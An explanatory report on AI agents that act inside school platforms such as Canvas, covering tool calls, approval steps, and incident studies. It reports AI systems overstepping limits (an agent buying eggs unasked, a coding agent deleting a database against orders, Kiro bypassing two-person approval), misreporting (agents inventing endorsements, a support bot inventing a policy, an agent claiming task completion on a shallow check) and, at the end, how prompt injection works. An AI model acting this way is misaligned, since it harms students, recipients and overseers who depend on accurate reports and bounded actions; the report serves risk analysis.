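# Generative AI that takes actions in schools and other institutions: risks, accountability and reversibility

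## How does generated text become an action?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in answer to a request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of writing and uses them to continue whatever text it receives, one short piece at a time. In recent years companies have connected these models to other software, including mail systems, databases and the platforms on which schools run their courses. A generative AI system is called an agent when these connections let its output carry out steps towards a goal. For example, a teacher who once used a chatbot to write a letter to parents can now ask an agent to send it as well.

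### The tool call

A language model produces only text, so it cannot send a letter by itself. Its text can change something outside the conversation only if a developer has set up another program to read it and act on it.

The developer first describes each operation that the model may request, giving its name, what it does and what information it needs. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, this description is a JSON schema, a machine-readable template that fixes which fields a request has and what may go in each. Glama's *send_conversation*, an entry in a public directory of tools for models, shows a schema for Canvas, a platform that many schools and universities use for coursework. Its fields include the course, a list of student numbers, a subject line of up to 255 characters and the message itself. The application passes these descriptions to the model along with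 the user's request.

The model can then reply in prose, or it can produce a tool call, structured text that names one of the operations and fills in the fields. Both are generated text and can contain the same sorts of mistake, but the surrounding software displays prose on a screen and executes a tool call as a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

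Once the operation has run, the software returns the result to the model as input, and the model either makes another tool call or gives the user a closing reply. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the application looks up the temperature, and the model reports it in a sentence. That tool only retrieves information, but if it moved a deadline instead, the same loop would produce an action, meaning a change that the agent makes outside the conversation.

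Before a call takes effect, the receiving system normally checks the agent's permissions, which determine what data it can reach and what operations it can perform. An agent usually inherits these from the account of the person using it, so the system treats its request much as it would treat a click by that person. The check covers only permissions, so because a teacher is allowed to message every student in a course, a mistaken message to all of them will pass.

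### A draft and an action can come from the same model

Many AI features in education produce a draft and take no further action. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI*, a help page for the university's staff, lists a button that summarises a discussion thread and a tool that writes quiz questions from course material. An instructor reads the result and then uses, corrects or discards it. A wrong summary can still mislead the instructor if they don't notice the error.

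An output that takes effect by itself has no such reader, even if the same model produced it. Suppose a model writes "Your essay is due on Friday" when the deadline is Thursday. In a chat window, the teacher copies the sentence, notices the mistake, corrects it, chooses the recipients and presses send. If a developer has connected the model to a messaging tool, the model can put the same sentence in one field of a tool call, and the software can send it with the wrong day within a second.

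Which of these happens depends on how the model is deployed. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes both a ready-made component that manages the calls automatically and manual handling for developers who need "custom control over tool execution". Manual handling gives developers an obvious place to add an approval step, where the agent waits for a person to accept or reject a proposed action. So to judge the risk, a school needs to know which model it is using, what the supplier has connected the model to, and what must happen before a call runs.

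### The IgniteAI Agent in Canvas

Instructure, the American company that sells Canvas, built an agent into the platform in 2026. Most AI tools can "suggest, draft, or summarize" but leave the user to do the clicking, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*, which presents the agent as a way to "close the gap between intent and action". Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-01-17)* (2026) introduced it as a preview for administrators in the United States and Latin America. Instructors in those regions got access in March, when Instructure said administrators at hundreds of institutions had already used it.

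In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, from the first half of 2026, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model that could equally well draft emails in a chat window. The agent can act in Canvas through Canvas's programming interfaces, the defined entry points that let one program read or change information in another. Instructure says the agent has access to more than 500 of them. The industry newsletter *On EdTech* repeats the figure, but it is Instructure's own. It also measures the agent's reach, not its competence, and one entry point may do no more than list the students in a course.

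Several of the functions Instructure listed at launch change what students see or have to do. The agent can draft and send them messages, set due dates, manage extensions, and create groups and "differentiation tags", labels that let an instructor give different work to different students. In the demonstration video, an Instructure engineer who also teaches calculus had the agent use some of these functions in sequence. It found the students who had scored under 70% on an assignment, created a remedial version for only those students, and prepared a message telling them about it.

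Instructure has also published a list of what the agent will not do. Some limits are deliberate: the agent acts only within the user's permissions, leaves review to the user, and does not modify grades in the Gradebook, the part of Canvas that holds marks. In a later marketing piece, *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, Instructure promises that the agent "can do anything you can do in Canvas", which for a teacher would include changing a grade. The specific exclusion of grade changes is probably more accurate, but an institution that depends on it should test it.

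Other limits were features that Instructure had not yet built, and these soon became outdated. At launch the agent could not carry out multi-step work across many courses in one request. By early March a single prompt could post an announcement to several courses, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-02)* (2026), and the later marketing page advertises bulk changes to due dates. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* (2026), a report from the company's annual conference, describes the agent restructuring modules across 50 courses at once. (Instructure paid the author's travel.) The agent could also detect at launch which course a user had open but not which page. In the demonstration, the engineer could write "this assignment" and the agent identified the right one. All of these claims come from Instructure or from an event it hosted, so they show what the company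 offers but provide little evidence of how reliably it works.

A university that uses Canvas does not necessarily have the agent. Stevens reports that free access to the premium AI features ended for American institutions on 31 July 2026, a month later than Instructure had first announced. The agent is now part of Canvas Next, one of three paid tiers, and Stevens chose a different one. Administrators must also grant access, because the permission is off by default, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-02-19)* (2026). Teachers have a separate switch. Instructure's *What are the available AI features in Canvas?* cautions that the company has fully tested the agent only in English.

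Where the agent is enabled, users review its proposed actions on an approval screen before they take effect in the course. The version that Instructure (2026) described in its March release notes was delayed from 23 to 25 March. It shows a draft of the action and where in Canvas it will occur, with buttons to approve or reject it. The user can also copy the content to use elsewhere, which leaves it as a draft. If the action would overwrite existing material, a second warning appears and the user must confirm. After approval, the user sees a summary of the completed work.

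In the demonstration, the agent stopped for approval at every step. Building a chapter of eleven lessons meant approving the module, then the assignments, then the transfer of each assignment into the module. The presenter called this "a lot of babysitting" and said the company was working on a single approval for a whole batch. According to the later marketing page, the agent checks in "at key points". The supplier evidently wants to reduce the number of approvals, which is a separate matter from how much protection each approval provides.

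### One request, step by step

Suppose a teacher types, "Remind everyone who has not handed in the essay." Instructure's *How to write a great prompt for IgniteAI Agent* contains nearly the same request as two prompts. The user first asks which students have not submitted a chemistry assignment, then asks the agent to send those students a reminder. Canvas's public documentation lets us trace the required steps, although the agent's internal order may differ.

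The agent must first work out which essay the teacher means by "the essay". It can access every course the teacher can, including old ones. The request is ambiguous if the course has both a draft essay and a final essay, or if the teacher has the wrong page open. An error here is hard to spot afterwards, because every later step can be carried out correctly on the wrong essay.

Next the agent selects the recipients, so it has to determine who "has not handed in" the work. Canvas already has a manual tool for messaging these students. According to Instructure's *How do I send a message to students from the Gradebook?*, the tool's category "Have not yet submitted" includes students to whom the teacher has already given a grade by hand, and leaving out excused students is optional. The list can therefore include a student who handed in a paper copy and got a mark for it, or one whom the teacher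 excused because of illness. The agent may or may not apply the same rule. A student with an extension is also hard to classify, since that student has not submitted but is not late either.

The manual tool has the same ambiguity, but makes it visible to the teacher. The teacher picks the category from a menu and, according to San Francisco State University's *Messaging Students who haven't submitted an Assignment*, can open the full list of recipients and untick individual names. With the agent, the model's interpretation of an English sentence replaces the menu choice. Teachers who follow Instructure's two-part version regain some of that visibility because they get the list before any message exists.

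Then the model writes the text, which can read fluently even when it contains errors. It may state the wrong deadline or a late penalty that the course does not have. It may also include a sentence that is true of most recipients but false of one, such as the student with the extension.

The agent now proposes the action by filling in a tool call. With invented student numbers, it might look like this:

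```
{
  "operation": "send_message",
  "recipients": ["1042", "1077", "1103"],
  "subject": "History essay",
  "body": "Your essay is due on Friday at 5 pm.",
  "group_conversation": false
}
```

The last four field names are real and come from Instructure's *Conversations*, the technical reference for Canvas messages. Small changes to their values can change who sees the messages. If the recipients field contains "course_" and a course number, the message goes to the whole class. Changing the final word to "true" turns the reminder into a group conversation in which all recipients may see all messages and replies. The three students would then learn who else is behind with the essay. Canvas user agschmid warned in *Conversations API* that revealing recipients to one another this way could breach FERPA, the American law on student records.

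When the value is "false", the safer setting, Canvas reuses any existing private conversation with the student and ignores the new subject line, so the essay reminder may appear under an old, unrelated heading. The user worked around this by switching on group conversation along with a setting for bulk messages, which kept the messages private. The tool in Glama's directory, which is separate from Instructure's agent, describes group conversation to the model as "required for custom subjects". A model that follows this description to get a proper subject line but leaves out the bulk setting would expose the list, even if nobody involved had been careless.

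The approval screen should appear at this point. The teacher sees the draft and where it will go, and approves or rejects it. The teacher can spot a wrong date by reading the draft, but a missing excuse or a forgotten paper copy is harder to notice, because the teacher would have to remember each student's situation and check it against the names.

Once the teacher approves the message, Canvas sends it. In the demonstration, each student received it individually from the instructor, and replies went back to the instructor. The message goes to the student's Canvas inbox and may also go to their email, depending on their settings, according to MSU Denver's *Use the Gradebook Option, “Message Students Who…”*. Deleting the conversation in Canvas removes it only from the teacher's own view, so the teacher has to correct any mistake with a second message.

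The result then returns to the model. When Canvas sends a bulk private mailing in the background, it immediately returns an empty list, and software has to check the mailing's progress with a separate request. An agent that mistook the empty list for a failure could propose the reminder again. Some students might also hand in the essay after the agent draws up its list of recipients but before the teacher approves the reminder, which would leave the list out of date.

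### Why institutions are a special case

A person who connects an agent to a private mailbox mostly puts their own affairs at risk, but a teacher who uses one in Canvas works with the records of other people, who had no say in it. The institution buys the platform, and the administrator switches on the agent. Instructors can opt out of using it themselves, but that doesn't protect a student whose marks another instructor's agent is sorting.

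An attack on Canvas in May 2026 gave an idea of how much data such a platform holds. The intruders may have obtained data on tens of millions of users at more than 8,000 customers, according to Times Higher Education's *Personalised phishing attacks likely after global Canvas hack*. Instructure's statement, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), listed names, email addresses, student ID numbers and messages among users. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the messages included private communications between students and teaching staff. ListEdTech reports that malicious code in a support ticket gave the intruder a key to the system, and the agent had no part in the attack by that account. But an agent working through a teacher's or administrator's account draws on the same kinds of record, as far as that account's permissions allow.

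The other difference is that the agent's messages carry the teacher's name, and with it the teacher's authority. A student who receives a message from a teacher about a deadline will usually believe it and act on it, because the teacher can enforce it. When asked whether students could tell which course content came from AI, Instructure's chief architect said that the agent does not currently label its output and that some institutions add a notice themselves. Without a notice, a student can't tell whether the teacher wrote a reminder or only glanced at it before approving it, and the deadline is binding in both cases.

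## What do recorded incidents show?

The possible mistakes in the essay reminder are inferred from how Canvas works. Public incident databases provide evidence of what has gone wrong in practice, summarising news reports and other accounts of harm involving AI. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) sorted 695 of these incidents by what broke down between an AI system and the people using or encountering it.

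### How the researchers chose the incidents

The analysis started from two databases, both copied on 17 June 2026. The AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, held 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database held 1,505, for a total of 3,754. Of the 30 distinct incidents whose entries had "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both databases.

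Many relevant entries do not mention an agent in the title, so the researchers searched for the names of 98 products, the databases' own "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its source reports and rejected 255. Of these, 135 did not involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that arose outside the interaction, for example in a dispute over training data.

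A check of 280 of the records that the search had passed over found 23 relevant ones. If that rate held for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure categories is probably more reliable than the counts.

The researchers built the categories from the incidents themselves. Two of them described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen cases, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds. The same two then coded 139 incidents separately. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and reached 0.95 for autonomy. These values show that the two coders interpreted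 the news reports similarly, but the reports may be wrong.

Autonomy has two levels in the study. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents (65%), meaning the user took part in each contribution the system made. It was high in the other 242 (35%), where the system took the lead and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or looked at the results.

Wang and colleagues also define an agent broadly. Their collection includes voice assistants, chatbots that invented newspaper articles, and a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Many of the low-autonomy incidents therefore involve no action by a generative AI agent. The 242 high-autonomy incidents are the closer comparison for schools considering an agent like the one in Canvas.

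### The twelve failure modes

Wang and colleagues group the failures into three stages: while the system is working, after an error has occurred, and over prolonged use. One incident can involve several failures, so the counts add up to more than the 695 incidents.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 |
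| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
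| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | People can't undo, correct or obtain redress for the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
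| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Access granted for one purpose carries over into others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgment or supervision | 54 | 49 | 5 |

### Doing more than the user asked

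Boundary violation is the most common failure in the collection. In a low-autonomy case, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The result was offensive, but she could discard it. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. The equivalent in a school would be an agent that writes to students who have not handed in an essay when the teacher only asked who they were.

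Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents in each group. The low-autonomy group has more of them, 170 against 91, because it is almost twice as large. In this collection, the two groups differ in what happened next, where the student had an unwanted picture and the journalist had paid for something.

### Seeing and limiting what the agent does

Limited visibility accounts for only 38 incidents. The true number is probably higher, because people who can't see what an agent did are less able to report it. At low autonomy, users typically missed one event or setting. Meta's AI app, for example, put personal conversations into a public feed without users fully realising it. At high autonomy, users could miss a whole series of steps, including ones that had not happened yet. An attacker who reached the control panel of a trading agent queued instructions to move funds, and nobody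 noticed the instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency was gone.

The 81 cases of insufficient control include a German man whose Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, began playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until the police came in and unplugged it. Users of more autonomous agents more often have to set limits before the work starts, and the agents may not follow them. One coding agent deleted a company's live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

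Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the limit is set. The model weighs a prohibition in a prompt against the rest of the text it receives, but if the agent lacks permission to use a tool, the call is blocked whatever the model writes. So a teacher who tells an agent "don't message anyone" has less protection than one whose agent has no access to the messaging tool.

Some products could only be fully on or fully off. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing the look of Apple's Weather app, Figma had to switch off the whole feature.

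### When stopping or repairing fails

The largest difference between low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents is how often people noticed the failure too late to stop it, which happened in about 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones. Agents can finish consequential work faster than anyone can react, and some never pause for approval. At a financial services firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left.

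In another 42 incidents, someone tried to intervene and failed. When the system had little autonomy, this often meant that a chatbot carried on, or got worse, after the user objected. When the system had a lot of autonomy, it could keep taking actions with further consequences while people struggled to stop it. For example, an Australian telecommunications company's software repeatedly sent technicians to jobs by mistake, despite staff attempts to stop it. Stopping the software would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

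Repair also failed in 42 incidents. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction lasted three days. The harm was serious, but Copilot was still producing the text, so Microsoft could in principle have fixed it. Agents with more autonomy changed things outside their own output. One was exploring a gym's booking system for its user when it removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, the agent replied that it could not restore the person's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and a student who lost a place on a full course because of somebody else's agent would be in much the same position.

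### Deployment matters as well as the model

Wang and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an institution or user deploys the agent, as well as on the model. The most important setting, in their view, is how much the agent completes before a person is involved again. As that amount grows, people have to repair mistaken changes that they could otherwise have rejected as wrong answers.

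In the egg purchase, for example, the same model would have returned a list of shops if it had only been able to search. Permissions can matter just as much. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro worked on a bug with an engineer's elevated access. Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to a live system, but the inherited access let the agent bypass that rule, and a cloud service went down in mainland China for about thirteen hours. A more capable model might have chosen a safer fix, but narrower access would have helped even if it hadn't.

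These cases make the argument plausible, but the study did not test it. The researchers compared different products, built on different models and used for different tasks. A proper test, which they propose, would keep the model and task the same and vary only the settings. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones come mostly from the later years, so some of the contrast may reflect newer systems or changes in news coverage.

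All twelve failure modes also appeared at both levels of autonomy. This suggests that lowering autonomy won't eliminate any of them, though it may make the consequences easier to contain. The evidence is limited because the categories came from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and broad categories will fit most things.

### What the counts cannot show

These numbers are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The databases contain only publicly reported incidents, and probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Organisations often catch errors internally and don't disclose them. A school therefore can't infer from the 261 boundary violations and 42 failed repairs which problem it is more likely to face.

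Two levels of autonomy are also too few for the decisions a school has to make. An agent counts as highly autonomous whether a teacher approves its plan beforehand or only reads a summary afterwards, although only approval beforehand could prevent a mistake. The Canvas agent is hard to classify because its autonomy seems close to low if it needs approval at every step, but closer to high if one approval covers a whole batch.

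A second collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), uses finer levels and separates actual harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It contains 487 records, including 336 in which a generative system acted. Among those 336, 54% of the records with fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those where the agent needed approval. This gap is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because 23 of the 25 records with approval came from researchers reporting weaknesses or staging demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone. The paper also adjusts the full collection for the mix of record types, which gives shares of 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. The adjusted figures still rest on very few real failures with approval, so they can't settle whether approval reduces harm.

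The registry is more useful on the question of attackers. It contains 82 failures in which an agent acted and no adversary had triggered it, and 77 of them caused actual harm. One common set of security tests, InjecAgent, covers only prompt injection, where an agent reads an outsider's text as material but treats it as an instruction. A supplier could pass all 1,054 of those tests and learn nothing about ordinary requests that go wrong. (Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in the subject, though this particular finding doesn't favour products that only block attacks.)

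Both teams found the same gaps in the public record. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records whether a checkpoint existed, how many actions followed the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. The registry's sources do not establish how safeguards performed in 390 of its 487 cases, and they rarely cover reversibility. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already argued that existing reporting processes leave out too much to explain such incidents, and that information such as the user's prompts would help.

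### Schools and universities barely appear

The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a page that gathers incidents under that label, listed 73 in late November 2026. Four have some link to education:

- A coding agent deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community.
- An agent on a scientific software project completed a task that the maintainers had set aside for a newcomer to learn from.
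- An agent that appeared to come from OpenAI reportedly tried to hack the civil rights website of the US Department of Education.
- Agents linked to OpenAI reportedly repurposed a restricted link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University.

None of these incidents involved a school's or university's own agent messaging students, changing their records or moving them between groups. The label misses some relevant entries, so the true number may be somewhat higher. One search of the AIAAIC repository for agent incidents in education found none, but this is weak evidence because agents are often left out of the entries. The OECD's incident monitor lists a case in which a professor's lecture notes and syllabus were deleted but were recoverable.

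The databases include many education incidents that don't involve agents. The AI Incident Database's *Educators* and *Students* pages list disputed exam grades that algorithms calculated in 2020, software that watches students during online exams, and a system that skipped or misread graduates' names at an Arizona college. In another case, Dartmouth's medical school reportedly used Canvas activity logs to accuse students of cheating. These incidents show how much harm an automated score or a misread record can do to a student.

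The small number of recorded incidents is weak evidence about whether agents in schools are safe. Instructors got access to the Canvas agent only in March 2026, three months before Wang and colleagues copied the incident databases. Many mistakes in a school would also be too small or too private to reach the news. A teacher who sends the wrong reminder will usually send a correction, and neither message is likely to end up in a public database.

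## What can go wrong when a system sends messages?

When an agent sends a message on a school's behalf, at least six things can go wrong. Several can happen in the same message, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

| Failure | Example in a school | What a checker would need in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | A student who handed in a paper copy gets a reminder about a missing essay | The list of recipients and each student's situation |
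| False content | The message gives Friday as the deadline, but the deadline is Thursday | The real deadline |
| Private data disclosed | A message to one family mentions another child's support plan | The text and the recipients side by side |
| Promise in the institution's name | A reply to a parent grants an extension that the course rules forbid | The rules, and who may waive them |
| Unwanted contact | An agent told to keep parents informed writes to them every evening | The history of earlier messages |
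| One error repeated across a list | The wrong deadline goes to 300 students | A careful look before the first message leaves |

Whether a message breaches privacy depends on who receives it. A sentence about a child's dyslexia is fine in a message to that child's parents, but it is a breach if it goes to another child's parents. A teacher who checks the wording and the addresses separately may therefore approve both and miss the problem. Unwanted contact is even harder to spot, because every message can be accurate and polite.

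Sending many messages makes the other failures worse. A teacher who types 30 reminders has 30 chances to notice a wrong date, while an agent that fills in one template gives the teacher only one. If the agent writes each message separately, the errors can differ between messages, and a teacher who reads only a few will miss some.

Schools use AI to translate messages to parents who don't read English. Klein (2026), in *Can Schools Trust AI to Translate for Non-English-Speaking Parents?*, names accuracy and privacy as the difficulties. If nobody on the staff reads the other language, nobody can check the translation, and a teacher can approve the English text without knowing what the parents received.

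### Deleting a message does not undo it

If an agent enters a wrong date in a calendar, someone may correct it before anyone relies on it, but a message takes effect when its recipient reads it. A student who reads that the deadline has passed may give up on the essay, and a parent who reads that a child never arrived at school may leave work to look for them. Deleting the message afterwards does not undo either action. Some mail systems hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. After that, the sender can only send a correction, which some people will read late or not at all.

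The sender also has to find out that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues draw on research into conversation, where people generally let speakers correct their own mistakes. That works badly if an AI agent writes the message and its user never reads it closely. The recipient may not object either, since the message carries the teacher's authority.

Agents can also be bad at deleting messages. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes an agent in a dispute over confidentiality. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly verifying that the sensitive information was gone. Even a successful deletion would not have removed any copy that someone else had already received.

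### A support bot that invented a policy

In April 2025 customers of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that the service logged them out whenever they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support. An AI system that signed its reply "Sam" told them that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but no such policy existed (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

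Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, publicly confirmed both facts, but the details are less certain. The best-known version of the email, in which one device per subscription is "a core security feature", comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as eWeek notes. The commercial damage is also uncertain, and nobody has published a figure. Goldman writes of a "wave of cancellations", eWeek mentions users who threatened to cancel, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* describes cancellations that "reportedly" followed.

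A race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, appears to have caused the logouts for people on slow connections. The company was still investigating when Truell apologised, so the honest answer to those customers was that nobody knew the cause yet. Sam's answer sounded more helpful, but it gave them a reason to stop reporting the bug. Similarly, if a student asks why a quiz closed early and a school's agent invents a rule about late starts, the student will probably accept it, and the teacher won't hear that the quiz is broken.

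Goldman treats Sam as a chatbot rather than an autonomous agent that completes tasks. The distinction hardly mattered to customers, because they received the reply as the company's official answer. People act on such statements long before any court decides whether the organisation must honour them.

Cursor refunded the programmer who had raised the issue, fixed the bug and began labelling AI replies in its support email, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. It kept AI as the first stage of support. Labels help by giving readers a reason to doubt a message, but they don't make it true, so a student who doubts a labelled message about a deadline still has to ask someone.

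### Emails that nobody asked for

AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and Google account. The project has published unusually frank reports about what the agents sent to people outside it.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four agents built on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. A school could not count on that protection, because an agent connected to its systems would have every parent's real address.

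One error grew as the agents repeated it. They had built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits, and they emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that Heifer had found the tool valuable, then that it had tested it, and then that it had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the refusal in its notes but still told strangers that the tool was "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning.

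When the agents promoted a puzzle game they had made, most of them wrote accurate emails at first, but after about five to ten they began inventing user numbers and testimonials from teachers. A person who read only the first five emails and approved the rest would have seen little wrong. The number of emails sent may not fully explain the change, though. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each, and GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements while Gemini's were truthful.

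The following month the organisers asked the agents to perform "random acts of kindness" and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and educators, as AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) recounts. (A Claude model wrote the narrative part of that page, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, but the project's logs and its organisers' statements support the main points.)

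On Christmas Day, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address, wrote the email and sent it about six minutes after its first log entry on the task. The organisers had asked for evidence of appreciation, but the agent marked the task complete after checking only that the count in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. Pike was furious and said so in public. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received.

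Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, which is probably right for any single email. He also admitted that recipients had reacted more negatively than the team expected, and that the team should have acted when the agents began writing to charities. The team changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Willison thought the errors in the messages were to be expected, and that the real fault was letting agents write to strangers without any human review.

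Willison at first thought a prompt was a weak remedy, since the organisers could have shut off the mail accounts. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer and a browser could register for a new account elsewhere. So removing the messaging tool is enough for a school only if its agent is confined to a fixed set of tools. If the agent can browse the web, the school also has to restrict which sites it can reach.

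Other people have since received unwanted messages of this kind. In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional emails that seem to come from asking an AI system to find 500 people, write each of them a customised message, and send it from the user's own account. Sloan infers this from how the emails read and gives no count. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, now gets email from senders that describe themselves as AI agents. One sender, whose email Schneier reproduces in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, complained that websites reward hiding by blocking bots that identify themselves just as they block bots that hide.

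### The alleged email to the FBI

In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had used their Gmail account to email the FBI without permission. News sites reported the claim on 20 September, including Hindustan Times in *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). The same day, the podcaster Katie Miller shared screenshots of the Reddit discussion on X, and her post drew more than 8.2 million views.

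The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT stating that it had searched the connected account and sent an email. Nobody has verified them, and no independent evidence confirms that the email was sent, according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). It is also unknown what the user asked for, or whether they approved the email without reading it.

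Even genuine screenshots would not prove that the email was sent, because a chatbot's report that it has sent an email is only generated text. In AI Village, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails for its online shop, but a follower of the project pointed out that it hadn't. A real email leaves better evidence, such as a copy in the Sent folder, an entry in the supplier's action log and a message in the FBI's inbox. The promise of "no more" unauthorised actions is also only generated text, so it offers little protection. For a user who fears a repeat, disconnecting the account is safer.

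Miller held up to $1 million of stock in xAI, which makes a rival to ChatGPT, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* (2026). She says her posts are her personal views and denies being paid for them. Her stake may help explain why the story spread, but it has no bearing on whether the Reddit user was telling the truth.

The story is also easy to confuse with a better-supported one from the month before. OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a Florida man's detailed plans to murder his former girlfriend, and the FBI received a report that led to his arrest. The headline of OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) credits ChatGPT, but OpenAI's safety system flagged the plans, and no agent sent messages from the man's email account.

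Schools should prevent what the allegation describes, whether or not it is true. They usually pass worries about a child's safety to a designated member of staff, who decides whom to tell. An agent that reads student messages and can write to any address could report a worry to someone else without going through that person.

### The record in schools and universities

The incident databases contain no harmful message sent by a school's or university's own agent. The closest cases are the AI Village emails, which went to educators among others. GPT-5.2 sent an unsolicited thank-you note to the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers.

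In an older university case, people chose to send a message that AI had written. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the mass shooting at Michigan State University, and a line at the end credited ChatGPT with the wording. Students objected, as the campus newspaper *The Vanderbilt Hustler* reported, and the office apologised. Their complaint was that the office had used a machine at all for a message of sympathy, so proofreading would have done little to help. Willison makes a similar point about Pike, arguing that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful.

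### When incoming text gives the orders

In prompt injection, unlike the cases so far, an outsider tries to make the agent misbehave. A language model receives the teacher's request and the email it should summarise as one run of text. Developers mark which part is the instruction and train the model to follow only that part, but no fixed rule separates the request from the email. The model may therefore act on a sentence in the email as if the teacher had written it.

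Schools take in a lot of text from outside, including mail from parents and strangers, shared documents and student essays. When an agent opens a student's file for a teacher, it works with the teacher's permissions, so the student's words reach a system that can do things the student can't. As agents send more of the world's email, more of the text schools receive will come from senders they know nothing about.

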